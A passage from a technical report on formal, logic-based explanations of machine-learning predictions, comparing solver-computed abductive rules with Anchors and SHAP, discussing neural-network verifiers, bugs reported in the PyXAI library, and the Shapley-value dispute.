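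Solvers do much better than this suggests because they learn from failed attempts. If a path in one tree requires an age over 50 and a path in another requires an age under 37, the solver can discard every combination that contains both. Marques-Silva writes that modern solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses, and complains that people wrongly take "NP-hard" to mean "impossible in practice". Random forests, boosted trees and decision lists are his main examples of models that are hard in theory but manageable. (An explanation of a decision list also has to exclude any earlier rules in the list that would give a different class.)

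The translation begins by creating a yes/no variable for each threshold in the trees. If the trees compare age with 25, 37 and 50, the program creates three variables for age. Each path through a tree then becomes a combination of these variables. Unlike Alibi's percentile cuts, this loses no information, because changing an age without crossing a threshold doesn't change the prediction.

Boosted trees also require arithmetic, since each tree contributes a score. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the model, the instance and the prediction in a logic that includes linear arithmetic. Other researchers use MaxSAT solvers, which find the solution with the greatest total weight. These solvers can find the largest lead another class could have over the predicted one, and the rule is sound if that lead is negative.

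For forests of moderate size, exact rules can be faster to compute than anchors. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) compared the two on 32 datasets with 4 to 64 features and up to 26 classes. Each forest had 100 trees, three to eight questions deep, and Anchors took 14 times as long as the exact method on average. The researchers tried 30 to 200 trees and chose 100 because it gave the best accuracy, not to speed up the solver. The depth is a more serious restriction, since many forests in use have much deeper trees.

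A later comparison, *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), found that Anchors took from under a second to tens of seconds, depending on the data and the model. PyXAI, a library that computes exact explanations, was much faster than Anchors on single decision trees. On random forests, a third method was faster than both on most datasets, but its rules had precisions of only about 0.8 to 0.9.

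So speed is a poor reason to choose Anchors for tree ensembles of this size, and a better reason is lack of access to the model.

### Minimal rules and smallest rules

These times are for minimal rules, from which no feature can be dropped. The deletion algorithm finds one with a single solver call per feature, so a model with 50 features needs 50 calls, though each call may be hard to solve.

Finding the smallest rule is harder because a minimal rule may be much longer than another minimal rule that shares none of its features. Removing features from the first will never lead to the second. One method instead builds up a list of requirements from counterexamples. For the instance (0, 0, 1, 1) in the four-feature model, it could go like this:

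- The program tries the empty set. The solver returns the counterexample (0, 0, 1, 0), which differs from the instance only in x4, so every sound rule has to include feature 4.
- The program tries {4}. The solver returns (1, 0, 0, 1), so every sound rule also has to include feature 1 or feature 3.
- The program tries {1, 4}, and the solver finds no counterexample. No smaller set meets both requirements, so this is a smallest rule.

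The method took three calls here, but the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features. Finding the smallest set that meets all the requirements is also NP-hard.

Even for a single decision tree, where a minimal sound rule is easy to compute, finding a smallest one is NP-hard, as Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. Of the explanation types studied in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, only the smallest rule remains intractable when an ensemble has few trees.

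Solving one hard problem can take less time than solving many easy ones. When a linear model abstains, a sound rule must guarantee that the model's score stays between two thresholds, and finding the smallest such rule is NP-hard. For the digit images on which the model abstained, Fernandes and Rocha found it in 0.17 seconds on average. An older method took 65 seconds to find a rule that is only minimal, meaning that no condition can be removed from it, because the method solves a separate optimization problem for each of the 784 pixels.

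### Why neural networks are harder

Each unit in a typical neural network is either on or off for a given input. Twenty units have about a million on/off patterns, and each additional unit doubles the number. A solver can skip many of these patterns if it can prove that certain units will stay on or off. But when most features are free to take any value, it can prove this for very few units. A single check is NP-complete, and deletion on a picture of 784 pixels needs 784 checks.

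The networks that Ignatiev and colleagues explained in 2019 had only 10 to 20 hidden units. Marques-Silva, a leading advocate of formal methods, said in 2026 that there had been "no observable improvements since then" for explanations that cover all of feature space. Neural networks have grown much larger over the same period.

In another talk from the same month, he lists neural networks as "hard in practice" until 2022 and as having "some practical scalability" by 2024. The two statements are compatible because the recent progress is on a weaker kind of explanation, which covers only inputs close to the instance.

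### Explanations within a distance

A set S of features is a distance-restricted explanation for an instance v if

> For every x in F with |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

The number ε is the largest change allowed in any one feature, though some researchers measure distance in other ways. As with ordinary abductive explanations, researchers usually also require that S contain no superfluous features.

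If S is empty, the definition requires that no small change to the input alter the prediction. This is the standard definition of robustness to adversarial examples, which researchers had studied for years before anyone used it for explanations. If the network is robust in this sense around an instance, the explanation contains no features. When S contains features, the test is the same except that those features are held fixed, so existing verifiers, which are solvers specialized for neural networks, can perform it.

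Limiting the distance from the input makes the solver's task easier because many units stay on or stay off under small changes. It also makes the explanation much weaker. In the four-feature model, if at most one feature of (0, 0, 1, 1) may change, only a change to x4 alters the class, so {4} becomes a sufficient explanation. But "IF x4 = 1 THEN 1" is false for (1, 0, 0, 1), which is two changes away.

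A distance-restricted rule is still sound if we write it out in full, with the features in S fixed and every other feature required to stay within ε of its value in the instance. The full rule therefore has a condition on every feature, and the short list that the user sees is only part of it. For digit images, Boumazouza and colleagues use ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The resulting rule covers slightly altered copies of one picture of a 7, but hardly ever a 7 written by someone else.

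Such a rule is useful to an engineer who wants to know which pixels make a prediction fragile. But it does little to help a person predict what the model will do with new inputs, which is what Ribeiro and colleagues wanted from a rule. The rule also depends on the chosen value of ε. Increasing ε can make an explanation insufficient, so a short explanation may only mean that ε was small.

### Making the checks cheaper

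VeriX, a tool from 2023, computes distance-restricted explanations of images with a verifier called Marabou. Its successor, VeriX+, makes fewer verifier calls by testing pixels in groups. It frees half of the remaining pixels at once, and if the verifier finds no counterexample, they can all stay free. Otherwise it splits the group and tries again. The order of testing affects both the computing time and the length of the explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues consider the choice of order circular, because it requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

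Another approach makes each call easier by shrinking the network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges units that behave alike and replaces each class's score with a range guaranteed to contain the true score. If the lowest score for the predicted class is above the highest score for every other class, the explanation is sufficient for the original network too. If the ranges overlap, the smaller network doesn't show whether the explanation is sufficient, and the program may have to split some merged units and try again.

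In a simplified example from the paper, a network with three input features predicts class 2. With features 2 and 3 fixed, the merged network gives class 1 a score between 12 and 28 and class 2 a score between 31 and 59, so these two features are sufficient. With only feature 3 fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap. After the program splits one unit off from the merged group, the ranges narrow to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55 and no longer overlap, so feature 3 is sufficient on its own. The program shows this without checking the full network.

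This reduced the average time per explanation from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, from 31 to 20 minutes for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. Anchors took about a second or less on all three, though most of its explanations were insufficient. Anchors is therefore faster than the exact methods for neural networks, but slower for linear models and forests.

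### Freeing many features at once

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, avoids most of the separate calls. It can't test each pixel alone and free all those that pass, because two features can be safe to free separately but not together, like x1 and x3 in the four-feature model.

FAME instead calculates how much harm the freed pixels could do in total. For each rival class i, it computes an upper limit on the rival's lead over the predicted class, valid for every input within the allowed distance. The limit is a linear formula, so it consists of a starting value bᵢ and a separate worst-case contribution cᵢⱼ from each pixel j. A set of pixels is safe to free if

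> bᵢ + (the sum of cᵢⱼ over the freed pixels j) ≤ 0 for every rival class i.

Each rival thus has a limit of −bᵢ, and each freed pixel uses up part of it. In an example from *FAME*, two rivals have limits of 10 and 20. Pixel 1 uses 2 and 8, pixel 2 uses 7 and 4, and pixel 3 uses 3 and 3. The program frees pixel 3 first because it uses at most 30% of either limit, compared with 40% for pixel 1 and 70% for pixel 2. It can then free pixel 1, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing pixel 2 as well would bring the first total to 12, which is over the limit, so pixel 2 stays in the explanation.

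The limits are conservative, so FAME only frees pixels that are safe to free, but it may keep some that it could have freed. To tighten the limits, FAME first assumes that only a few pixels vary, frees what it can, and recalculates. A final run of VeriX+ can then remove any unnecessary pixels that remain.

The table gives average results for two networks that classify handwritten digits and two that classify traffic signs. The convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image.

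| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

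FAME alone is faster in every case, and its explanations are shorter in all but one. But the networks are tiny, with only 20 hidden units in the fully connected ones, about as many as in the 2019 networks. The explanations also still contain over a hundred pixels.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network, ResNet-2B, with five convolutional and two ordinary layers. It classifies 1,024-pixel photographs from CIFAR-10 and was trained to resist small changes. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed fewer than six pixels on average, but repeated rounds freed 476, in about 32 minutes on a data-center graphics processor. Over the whole dataset, the full procedure freed an average of only 241. The explanations kept about half to three quarters of the picture, with no guarantee that all those pixels were necessary.

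*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) explains networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are typical parts of training pictures. Its rules list similarities instead of pixels, such as how closely one part of a picture matches a certain bird's wing. A part that is very close to one prototype must be far from prototypes unlike it, so a few similarities limit the rest. The program adds similarities until these limits guarantee the class, without using a solver. However, the conditions are about the network's internal representation, so a person can't check them on a new picture without running part of the network. The method works only for networks with this design.

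### Transformer language models

No one seems to have computed abductive explanations for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* discusses an extension to language, but the experiments in its main text are all on images. One obstacle is the number of possible inputs. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words), so a rule that leaves five tokens free has to hold for about 3 × 10²³ texts.

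Another obstacle is that transformers multiply input-dependent quantities together and divide by such quantities in their normalization steps (Somani, 2026, *Towards Verifiable Transformers*). Solvers for linear arithmetic can't handle either operation directly.

Somani proves a different kind of claim, that a small part of a transformer makes the same choice as a short program. The first model has about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It learned to close quotation marks and brackets, and each task has 128 possible inputs. Somani acknowledges that one could check the agreement by trying every input.

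The second model is the size of GPT-2, but Somani removed its normalization steps and replaced some of its attention heads, which relate tokens to each other, with simple programs. The proofs took 67 seconds and cover only the choice between a single and a double quotation mark on 1,280 prompts. They apply to the rebuilt model, not the original.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines two models without rebuilding them: BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, with 124 million. It tests whether the output stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which is the robustness check with no features fixed. At a radius of 0.002, the method first certified 54% of the GPT-2 samples. Deliberate attacks then broke two certificates at smaller radii, so the researchers increased the safety margin, which lowered the share to 40%.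 No attack succeeded after that, but a margin chosen this way does not prove robustness. Changes this small are also very unlikely to turn one word into another.

Anchors has produced rules for Llama 3 8B, which is about 65 times as large as GPT-2, but it took several minutes per prediction. Anyone who wants an if-then rule for a model of that size currently has to use one found by sampling.

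## Whether the tools that promise exact rules deliver them

The guarantee behind an abductive explanation comes from its definition, but users get the output of a program, which can have bugs. Marques-Silva, a longtime proponent of these guarantees, concedes that they "only matter if the implemented explainers can be validated for bugs".

In *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2025), he and three co-authors supplied the main evidence that this is a real problem. They tested PyXAI, the library that computed exact explanations of decision trees much faster than Anchors, by checking its explanations of random forests and boosted trees against the formal definitions. For an abductive explanation, they checked whether the listed features guarantee the prediction and, if so, whether any could be dropped. They also checked contrastive explanations for superfluous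 features.

Some abductive explanations were insufficient, and many more were sufficient but not minimal. The library's developers replied in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, a page on the PyXAI website, where they accepted part of the criticism and rejected most of it.

### When the trees tie

PyXAI's developers confirmed that it mishandled ties in random forests with two classes, where equal numbers of trees can vote for each class. This sometimes produced incorrect explanations.

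A forest of two trees shows how a mistake about ties can make a false rule look proved. One tree votes for class 1 when x1 = 1, and the other when x2 = 1. Ties go to class 0, so the forest predicts class 1 only for (1, 1). Any sound rule for that instance must therefore mention both features.

Suppose a program looks for counterexamples by using the solver to find an input on which more than half of the trees vote for class 0. *PyXAI* (Audemard, Marquis and colleagues, 2026), a talk by the library's developers, uses a formula of this kind for a forest of three trees, which can't tie. With two trees, "more than half" means both, so only (0, 0) qualifies. The solver finds no counterexample to "IF x1 = 1 THEN 1", and the program reports the rule as sound, even though the forest ties on (1, 0) and predicts class 0 there.

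The PyXAI developers fixed the fault. They think such cases are infrequent and would probably be rarer still in forests with more trees. That is plausible, but any forest with an even number of trees can in principle tie.

### Why "not minimal" depends on the definition

The developers attribute most of the other discrepancies to different definitions. Huang and colleagues build explanations from the instance's feature values, such as "A = 25", whereas PyXAI builds them from the conditions that the trees test, such as "A > 5".

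The reply illustrates this with a model that has a numeric feature A and a yes/no feature B. The model predicts "yes" when A is above 5 and at most 30, or when A is above 5 and B is false. For the instance A = 25 with B false, it predicts "yes".

With feature values, the only abductive explanation is {A}. If A = 25, the model predicts "yes" whatever B is. B alone isn't enough, because the model predicts "no" when A = 3 and B is false.

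The trees' conditions provide three facts about the instance: A > 5, A ≤ 30 and B is false. The table shows the result of testing every combination of one or two of them.

| Conditions | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| A > 5, A ≤ 30 | none |
| A > 5, B false | none |
| A ≤ 30, B false | A = 3, B false |
| A > 5 | A = 40, B true |
| A ≤ 30 | A = 3, B false |
| B false | A = 3, B false |

There are therefore two abductive explanations, "A > 5 and A ≤ 30" and "A > 5 and B false". Neither would still guarantee the prediction if any of its conditions were removed.

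If PyXAI returns "A > 5 and B false", a checker that looks only at the features reduces the explanation to {A, B}. It marks this as not minimal because {A} is sufficient, but it tests {A} using "A = 25", a much stronger condition than "A > 5". Dropping the condition on B from PyXAI's rule leaves "IF A > 5 THEN yes", which is false for A = 40 with B true. PyXAI and the checker are each correct under their own definition of minimality.

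The same defense doesn't work for insufficient explanations. If a rule made of tree conditions is sound, fixing its features at the instance's values makes all those conditions true, so the features are also sufficient under the definition Huang and colleagues use. An explanation that fails their test is therefore wrong under PyXAI's definition too, and the developers were right to treat the tie-breaking fault as a bug.

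### Which definition is more useful

The PyXAI developers argue that their rules reveal more about the model. Suppose a model uses a patient's age and vaccination status to decide whether the patient may have a drug. A doctor might see nothing wrong with "yes, because the patient is 25". The rule "yes, because the patient is over 5 and unvaccinated" also covers six-year-olds, so a doctor who knows that children shouldn't have the drug would see that the model is faulty.

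The case is stronger for contrastive explanations. Audemard and colleagues describe a bank that grants a loan to anyone with an income of at least $30,000, and to anyone with at least $20,000 who has repaid a previous loan. The bank declines an applicant who earns $18,000 and has never repaid a loan. A definition that minimizes the number of changed features gives the explanation "change your income", which omits the amount needed. An explanation that uses the tree's conditions tells the applicant to either earn at least $30,000 or earn at least $20,000 and repay a loan.

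Huang and colleagues use the standard definition in much of the field, and a user who reads "abductive explanation" may well assume it. But the PyXAI developers point out that some of PyXAI's critics have themselves published work on more general explanations and on background knowledge.

Neither group has changed its definition since. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026), by all four critics and Peter Stuckey, still defines explanations by feature values. Marques-Silva also defined them this way in July 2026, when he cited the PyXAI study as a demonstration that public explainers can have bugs. He did not discuss the developers' objection. Audemard and colleagues maintain that counting changed features makes sense only when every feature is a yes/no question.

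PyXAI also offers more than one kind of abductive explanation. A "sufficient reason" has no superfluous conditions. A "majoritary reason" is quicker to compute because it has to guarantee the votes of a fixed majority of the trees, with each tree considered separately. In one forest of three trees, the instance (1, 1, 1, 1) has the sufficient reason "x1 = 1 and x4 = 1", but a majoritary reason also includes x3 = 1. With x1 and x4 fixed, either the first or the third tree can vote against the prediction, but not both, so the prediction holds without x3 = 1. The majoritary reason includes it because checking each tree separately doesn't detect that the two trees can't both vote against the prediction. Both rules are sound, so the extra condition is not evidence of a bug.

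### Conditions that can't all change independently

Turning thresholds into yes/no variables can also introduce errors. One dataset in the talk has 13 features, but the forests trained on it had an average of 230 such variables. Many of these concern the same feature, so they depend on each other. Unless the formula includes a constraint that captures this dependence (a domain theory), the solver can produce impossible combinations, such as "income ≤ 10" being true while "income ≤ 15" is false.

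Without the domain theory, an abductive explanation is still sound but may be longer than necessary, because the solver rules out some impossible counterexamples as well as the real ones. A contrastive explanation, however, can be false, because the change it proposes may lead only to an impossible input.

Huang and colleagues reported that PyXAI returned false contrastive explanations for a random forest and a set of boosted trees. The PyXAI developers reply that the library doesn't return them when the user turns on the domain theory, as they should. For the forest, the reported explanation was the condition comparing x1 with 6.5. With the domain theory, PyXAI instead returns the condition comparing x7 with 0.411, which the developers say is correct. This means the algorithm works, but a user can still get a false explanation by running it with the wrong settings.

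### The formula and the model that runs

A solver proves statements about a formula, so its results apply to the deployed model only if the formula and the model always agree. Anchors avoids this problem by running the model itself.

A mismatch can easily arise with random forests. In the original version, each tree has one vote, but scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, weights the votes, as Izza and colleagues note. Suppose three of five trees choose "approve" with a weight of 0.6 each, and the other two choose "decline" with a weight of 1 each. Approval wins the majority vote, but declining wins the weighted vote by 2.0 to 1.8. A rule proved for majority voting could therefore be false for the forest that the bank runs.

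Software updates can have the same effect. XGBoost adds a base score to the trees' output, and newer versions store this score differently. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, PyXAI gave wrong predictions and explanations for models from XGBoost versions after 1.7.3 until PyXAI 2.0.0 fixed the problem. For two classes, XGBoost converts a base score p to ln(p/(1 − p)) before adding it, so a base score of 0.2 adds about −1.39. If a model's trees add up to 1.0, the total is −0.39 and the model predicts the negative class, but a formula that omits the base score would predict the positive one. PyXAI 2.0.0 also corrected how the library handles discrete features in LightGBM models.

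Even a formula with the right structure usually assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If a classifier predicts class 1 for totals above 0.6, its prediction for these inputs depends on the order of addition.

Rounding matters only when two scores are very close. Izza and colleagues give an example with six boosted trees that identify iris species from flower measurements. For one flower, a petal length of 1.4 cm alone guarantees the prediction "setosa". It fixes setosa's score at 0.72284, and no other species can score above 0.64125. Rounding errors for sums this small are below a millionth, so they can't change the prediction.

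With more trees, a program can allow for rounding by requiring the predicted class's score to lead every other class's by a minimum amount. If 100 trees each contribute at most 0.5 to a score, adding the contributions in 32-bit arithmetic causes an error of at most about 0.0003. A rule that guarantees a lead of more than 0.0006 therefore holds regardless of the order in which the computer adds them. Some rules would need an extra condition to guarantee that lead.

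Developers can catch many mismatches by comparing the formula's predictions with the model's on a large number of inputs. They can also test a finished rule on random inputs that it covers. In the two-tree forest, half of the inputs covered by "IF x1 = 1 THEN 1" are counterexamples, so a few samples would expose the error. Such a test would probably miss errors that affect very few inputs.

### Checking the solver's answer

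Solvers are complicated programs too. If a solver returns a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the model on it, but if the solver reports that there is none, the user has to trust a search that may have covered billions of cases.

Many solvers can therefore write out a proof that a much simpler program can check step by step. For the rule "IF x3 = 1 AND x4 = 1 THEN 1" in the four-feature model, the proof is just that a counterexample would need x1 to be both 0 and 1.

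Checking that the rule is also minimal requires a counterexample for each condition that might be dropped. For this rule, the two counterexamples that stopped the deletion algorithm are enough. A rule with ten conditions would need one proof and ten counterexamples, and the bank could run all ten counterexamples on its real model.

The proof still applies only to the formula. In the two-tree forest, the faulty formula requires x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, which contradicts the rule's condition x1 = 1. A proof checker would accept this argument even though the rule is false.

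### Programs with proofs of their own

Some researchers prove that the explainer itself is correct. Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, did this for monotonic classifiers, where a higher feature value never lowers the class. They wrote the explanation algorithms in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and proved them correct. Coq then generated the program from the proved version, which avoids the mistakes people make when coding an algorithm by hand.

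Monotonic classifiers suit this approach well because the algorithms only have to run the model on extreme inputs, without a solver or a formula for the model's internals. The guarantee depends on the model being monotonic or at least stable, a broader class to which Hurault and Marques-Silva extended the proof. If a bank wrongly assumes that its model meets this condition, a certified program can return a false rule.

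Hurault now leads ForML, a French research project on certified reasoning about machine learning. The project's web page, *Formally Certified Reasoning in Machine Learning*, describes how to make explainers trustworthy, either by proving the program correct or by having it produce a certificate for each answer. The project also works on verifying that decision tree models are stable, which would prove a property that is otherwise assumed.

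Certification has since extended to other tasks. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) covers listing explanations for monotonic classifiers. In *Formally Correct Search for Interpretable DNFs* (2026), Bousdira, Cooper and Hurault verified a translation into logic, the step that ordinary solver proofs leave unchecked. Their program, however, searches for new models in which a few features are always enough to explain a decision, rather than explaining existing models. In their experiments, the new models were as accurate as random forests.

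For random forests, certification is at an early stage. *Formally Certified Random Forest Explainer*, by the developer rozlynd, is a program proved correct in Coq that follows Marques-Silva's definitions. It uses the computer's own floating-point numbers, but it is described as a work in progress, and for now it runs on a forest written into its source code.

If Clive's bank tells him that its explanation is "formally guaranteed", he should ask which definition it satisfies, which inputs the proof covers, how anyone checked the program and its translation of the model, and which version of the program the bank used. PyXAI 1.1.1 included fixes for the bugs that Huang and colleagues had reported, but it could still give wrong explanations for newer XGBoost models.

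## Whether a sufficient set of features is a faithful account of the model

Suppose the bank's software has no bugs and gives Clive a sound, minimal rule. Whether that rule is the reason the model declined him depends on what counts as a faithful explanation. A faithful explanation could be one that predicts the model's outputs, names the features they depend on, or describes how the model computes them. Soundness guarantees that the rule correctly predicts the model's output for every input it covers, but little else.

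### What the tree did

For the instance (0, 0, 1, 1), the four-feature tree tests x1, x2 and x4, yet one of the two abductive explanations is "IF x3 = 1 AND x4 = 1 THEN 1". This rule poorly describes how the tree reached its prediction, because it includes x3, which the tree did not test, and omits x1 and x2.

A better solver wouldn't help, because a different tree can compute the same function:

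- If x4 = 1 and x3 = 1, the class is 1.
- If x4 = 1 and x3 = 0, the class is 1 when x1 = 0 and 0 when x1 = 1.
- If x4 = 0, the class is the value of x3 when x1 = 1 and the value of x2 when x1 = 0.

Both trees give the same class to all sixteen inputs, so they have the same abductive explanations. For (0, 0, 1, 1), the new tree tests only x4 and x3, so {3, 4} contains exactly the features it uses. Abductive explanations are defined only by a model's inputs and outputs, so they cannot distinguish two models that compute the same outputs in different ways.

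Logic-based researchers tend to see this as a strength. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, study automata, simple machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. One of their automata accepts "bbbbb", reaching an accepting state after two letters and staying there. The third letter alone is a minimal explanation, because the automaton accepts every five-letter word with "b" in third place. They warn that someone who follows the automaton's steps might incorrectly pick the first two letters. "Incorrectly" seems too strong, since those two letters are also sufficient and guaranteed acceptance before the automaton read the third.

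Paths through decision trees often include unnecessary conditions, so Marques-Silva likewise concludes that trees need explaining and shouldn't serve as explanations themselves. That is right for a customer who wants a short rule to rely on, but an engineer repairing the tree needs the path, because that is what she can edit.

Minimal sound rules are better at identifying the features on which the output depends. If a feature never affects the model's output, no minimal rule over the full feature space includes it, because dropping it could never create a counterexample. Domain constraints can break this guarantee, as they do for Cooper and Amgoud's two-feature classifier. A rule can also omit features that matter just as much as the ones it includes. The rule on x3 and x4 leaves out x1, although it would still be sound with x1 = 0 in place of x3 = 1.

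### One prediction, many rules

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, examine a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis. One patient is over five, lives in a city, and has neck stiffness, seizures, a headache and petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin), but isn't vomiting. The tree's prediction for this patient has four abductive explanations:

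- petechiae
- over five, with neck stiffness
- over five, without vomiting
- over five, living in a city, with seizures and a headache

All four are sound and minimal. A doctor who saw only "over five, without vomiting" would not learn that the petechiae alone guarantee the prediction, and she might well distrust the model because the explanation is so odd.

An explanation that guarantees a prediction can leave out a relevant feature, and even a specialist can overlook this. Marques-Silva discusses a decision list that gives class 0 to an input with x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0, x4 = 1 and x6 = 1. He shows that the values of x3, x4 and x6 guarantee this class and calls x2 irrelevant. But the values of x1, x2, x4 and x6 also guarantee it, and dropping any of those four loses the guarantee. So x2 is relevant by his own definition, even though it is missing from the explanation he chose.

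A feature is relevant to a prediction if at least one abductive explanation includes it, and necessary if all of them do. For the meningitis patient, seven of the nine features are relevant, coma and gender are irrelevant, and no feature is necessary. In the four-feature model, x4 is necessary, x1 and x3 are relevant, and x2 is irrelevant.

Because of the duality with contrastive explanations, relevance and necessity also describe what could change the prediction. A feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose change can alter the class, and necessary exactly when changing it alone can do so. A solver can test necessity with a single query that holds every other feature at its current value. For the meningitis patient, changing any single feature is not enough to alter the prediction, and the smallest contrastive explanation is age and petechiae together.

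Listing every rule avoids a misleading choice among them. Cuartas Granada and colleagues do this for automata that detect malicious network traffic, find patterns in DNA and check paths through mazes, with an average of 50 abductive and 255 contrastive explanations per input. That is too many for a person to read, and the number can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a model has 20 pairs of yes/no features and predicts class 1 when every pair contains at least one 1. If all 40 features are 1, choosing any one feature from each pair gives an abductive explanation, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of them. The only contrastive explanations are the 20 pairs, so they summarize the prediction far better.

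Another remedy is to combine the rules into scores. Formal feature attribution, which Cuartas Granada and colleagues use, scores each feature by the share of abductive explanations that include it. This measure gives a one-condition rule and a four-condition rule equal weight, although they call it unbiased. For the meningitis patient, age scores 3/4, while petechiae score 1/4, the same as living in a city. In their maze example, the last of 13 moves guarantees by itself that the path fails, but it scores 1/8, lower than the 5/8 for the eleventh move, which is never sufficient alone.

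### The dispute over Shapley values

SHAP also scores features, and the logic-based researchers have used relevance to criticize its scores. Their main argument concerns exact Shapley values, which SHAP approximates. Computing a Shapley value involves fixing some features at the instance's values and averaging the model's output over all values of the others. A feature's score is the change in this average from fixing that feature too, averaged over all orders of fixing the features.

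Marques-Silva gives a function of four features for which the scores and the rules disagree:

| x1, x2, x3 | Class if x4 = 0 | Class if x4 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The instance is (1, 1, 1, 1), with class 0. Setting x1, x2 and x3 to 1 guarantees class 0 whatever x4 is, and {1, 2, 3} is the only abductive explanation. Feature 4 is therefore irrelevant. Its score comes from these averages:

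| Features fixed before x4 | Average output | Average after fixing x4 = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| any one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| any two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, x4 is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its score is the average of the four changes, 11/64 or about 0.17. Each of the other features scores about −0.12. x4 therefore has the largest score, although it appears in no minimal rule.

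Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations and that no tool that approximates them can be guaranteed not to mislead. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one instance, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature ranks first for at least one instance. As shares of all instances, the figures are about 10% and 0.2%. In the meningitis tree, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible patients.

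One reply is that the critics ignore the sign of the scores. In the truth table, x4 = 1 makes class 1 more likely, so its positive score counts against the actual prediction of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this because x4 plays no part in either securing class 0 or changing it. Their own counts suggest that the reply covers most cases. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 105,000 instances, but in only about 12,000 if the two scores must have the same sign.

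A more general reply is that attribution by Shapley value measures how far a feature's value shifts the average output, while selection by relevance concerns what guarantees the prediction. For (0, 0, 1, 1) in the report's usual four-feature model, the Shapley values are 0.29 for x4, 0.13 for x3, 0.04 for x1 and −0.08 for x2. The irrelevant x2 has a larger absolute value than the relevant x1, but its score is still informative, because x2 = 0 rules out one of the two ways to reach class 1 when x1 = 0.

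Huang and Marques-Silva raise this reply and say they would be mystified if the scores had any meaning that didn't mislead people. They point out that advocates of Shapley values had promised a score of zero for any feature with no influence on the prediction. If "influence" means relevance, the truth table shows that this promise is false. But the mathematics guarantees a zero only for features that never change any of the averages, and x4 changes several. The example shows that Shapley values are a bad guide to which features secure a prediction, a narrower conclusion than the critics draw.

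Some of their other examples depend on how the classes are numbered. In one example, x1 alone determines whether the class is 1, yet x1 scores zero for an input in that class. The calculation averages the class labels 0, 1, 2, 5 and 8 as if they were quantities. Scoring the probability of class 1 instead gives x1 a score of 0.5 and the other two features zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) avoids this difficulty by constructing examples of misleading scores for models that predict real numbers.

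The critics have since turned to repairing attribution. Marques-Silva subtitled his July 2026 talk "From SHAP to nuSHAP", and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* discusses replacements borrowed from measures of voting power. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains why a repair is possible. A Shapley value is always defined for a particular game, and SHAP's use of the average output is only one choice. One could instead give a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise, so that irrelevant features always score zero. For the meningitis patient, petechiae would then score 0.57 and age 0.26, whereas counting rules ranks age above petechiae.

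### Measuring faithfulness from outputs

A bank that uses sampled rules needs a measure of faithfulness that doesn't require a solver. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two. They begin by asking that explanations reflect a classifier's inner workings, but both measures use only its outputs:

> consistency = Pr[ f(z) = f(v) | z gets the same explanation as v ]
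>
> sufficiency = Pr[ f(z) = f(v) | z meets the conditions of v's explanation ]

Here z comes from the inputs that arise in practice. For an anchor, sufficiency is simply precision on those inputs.

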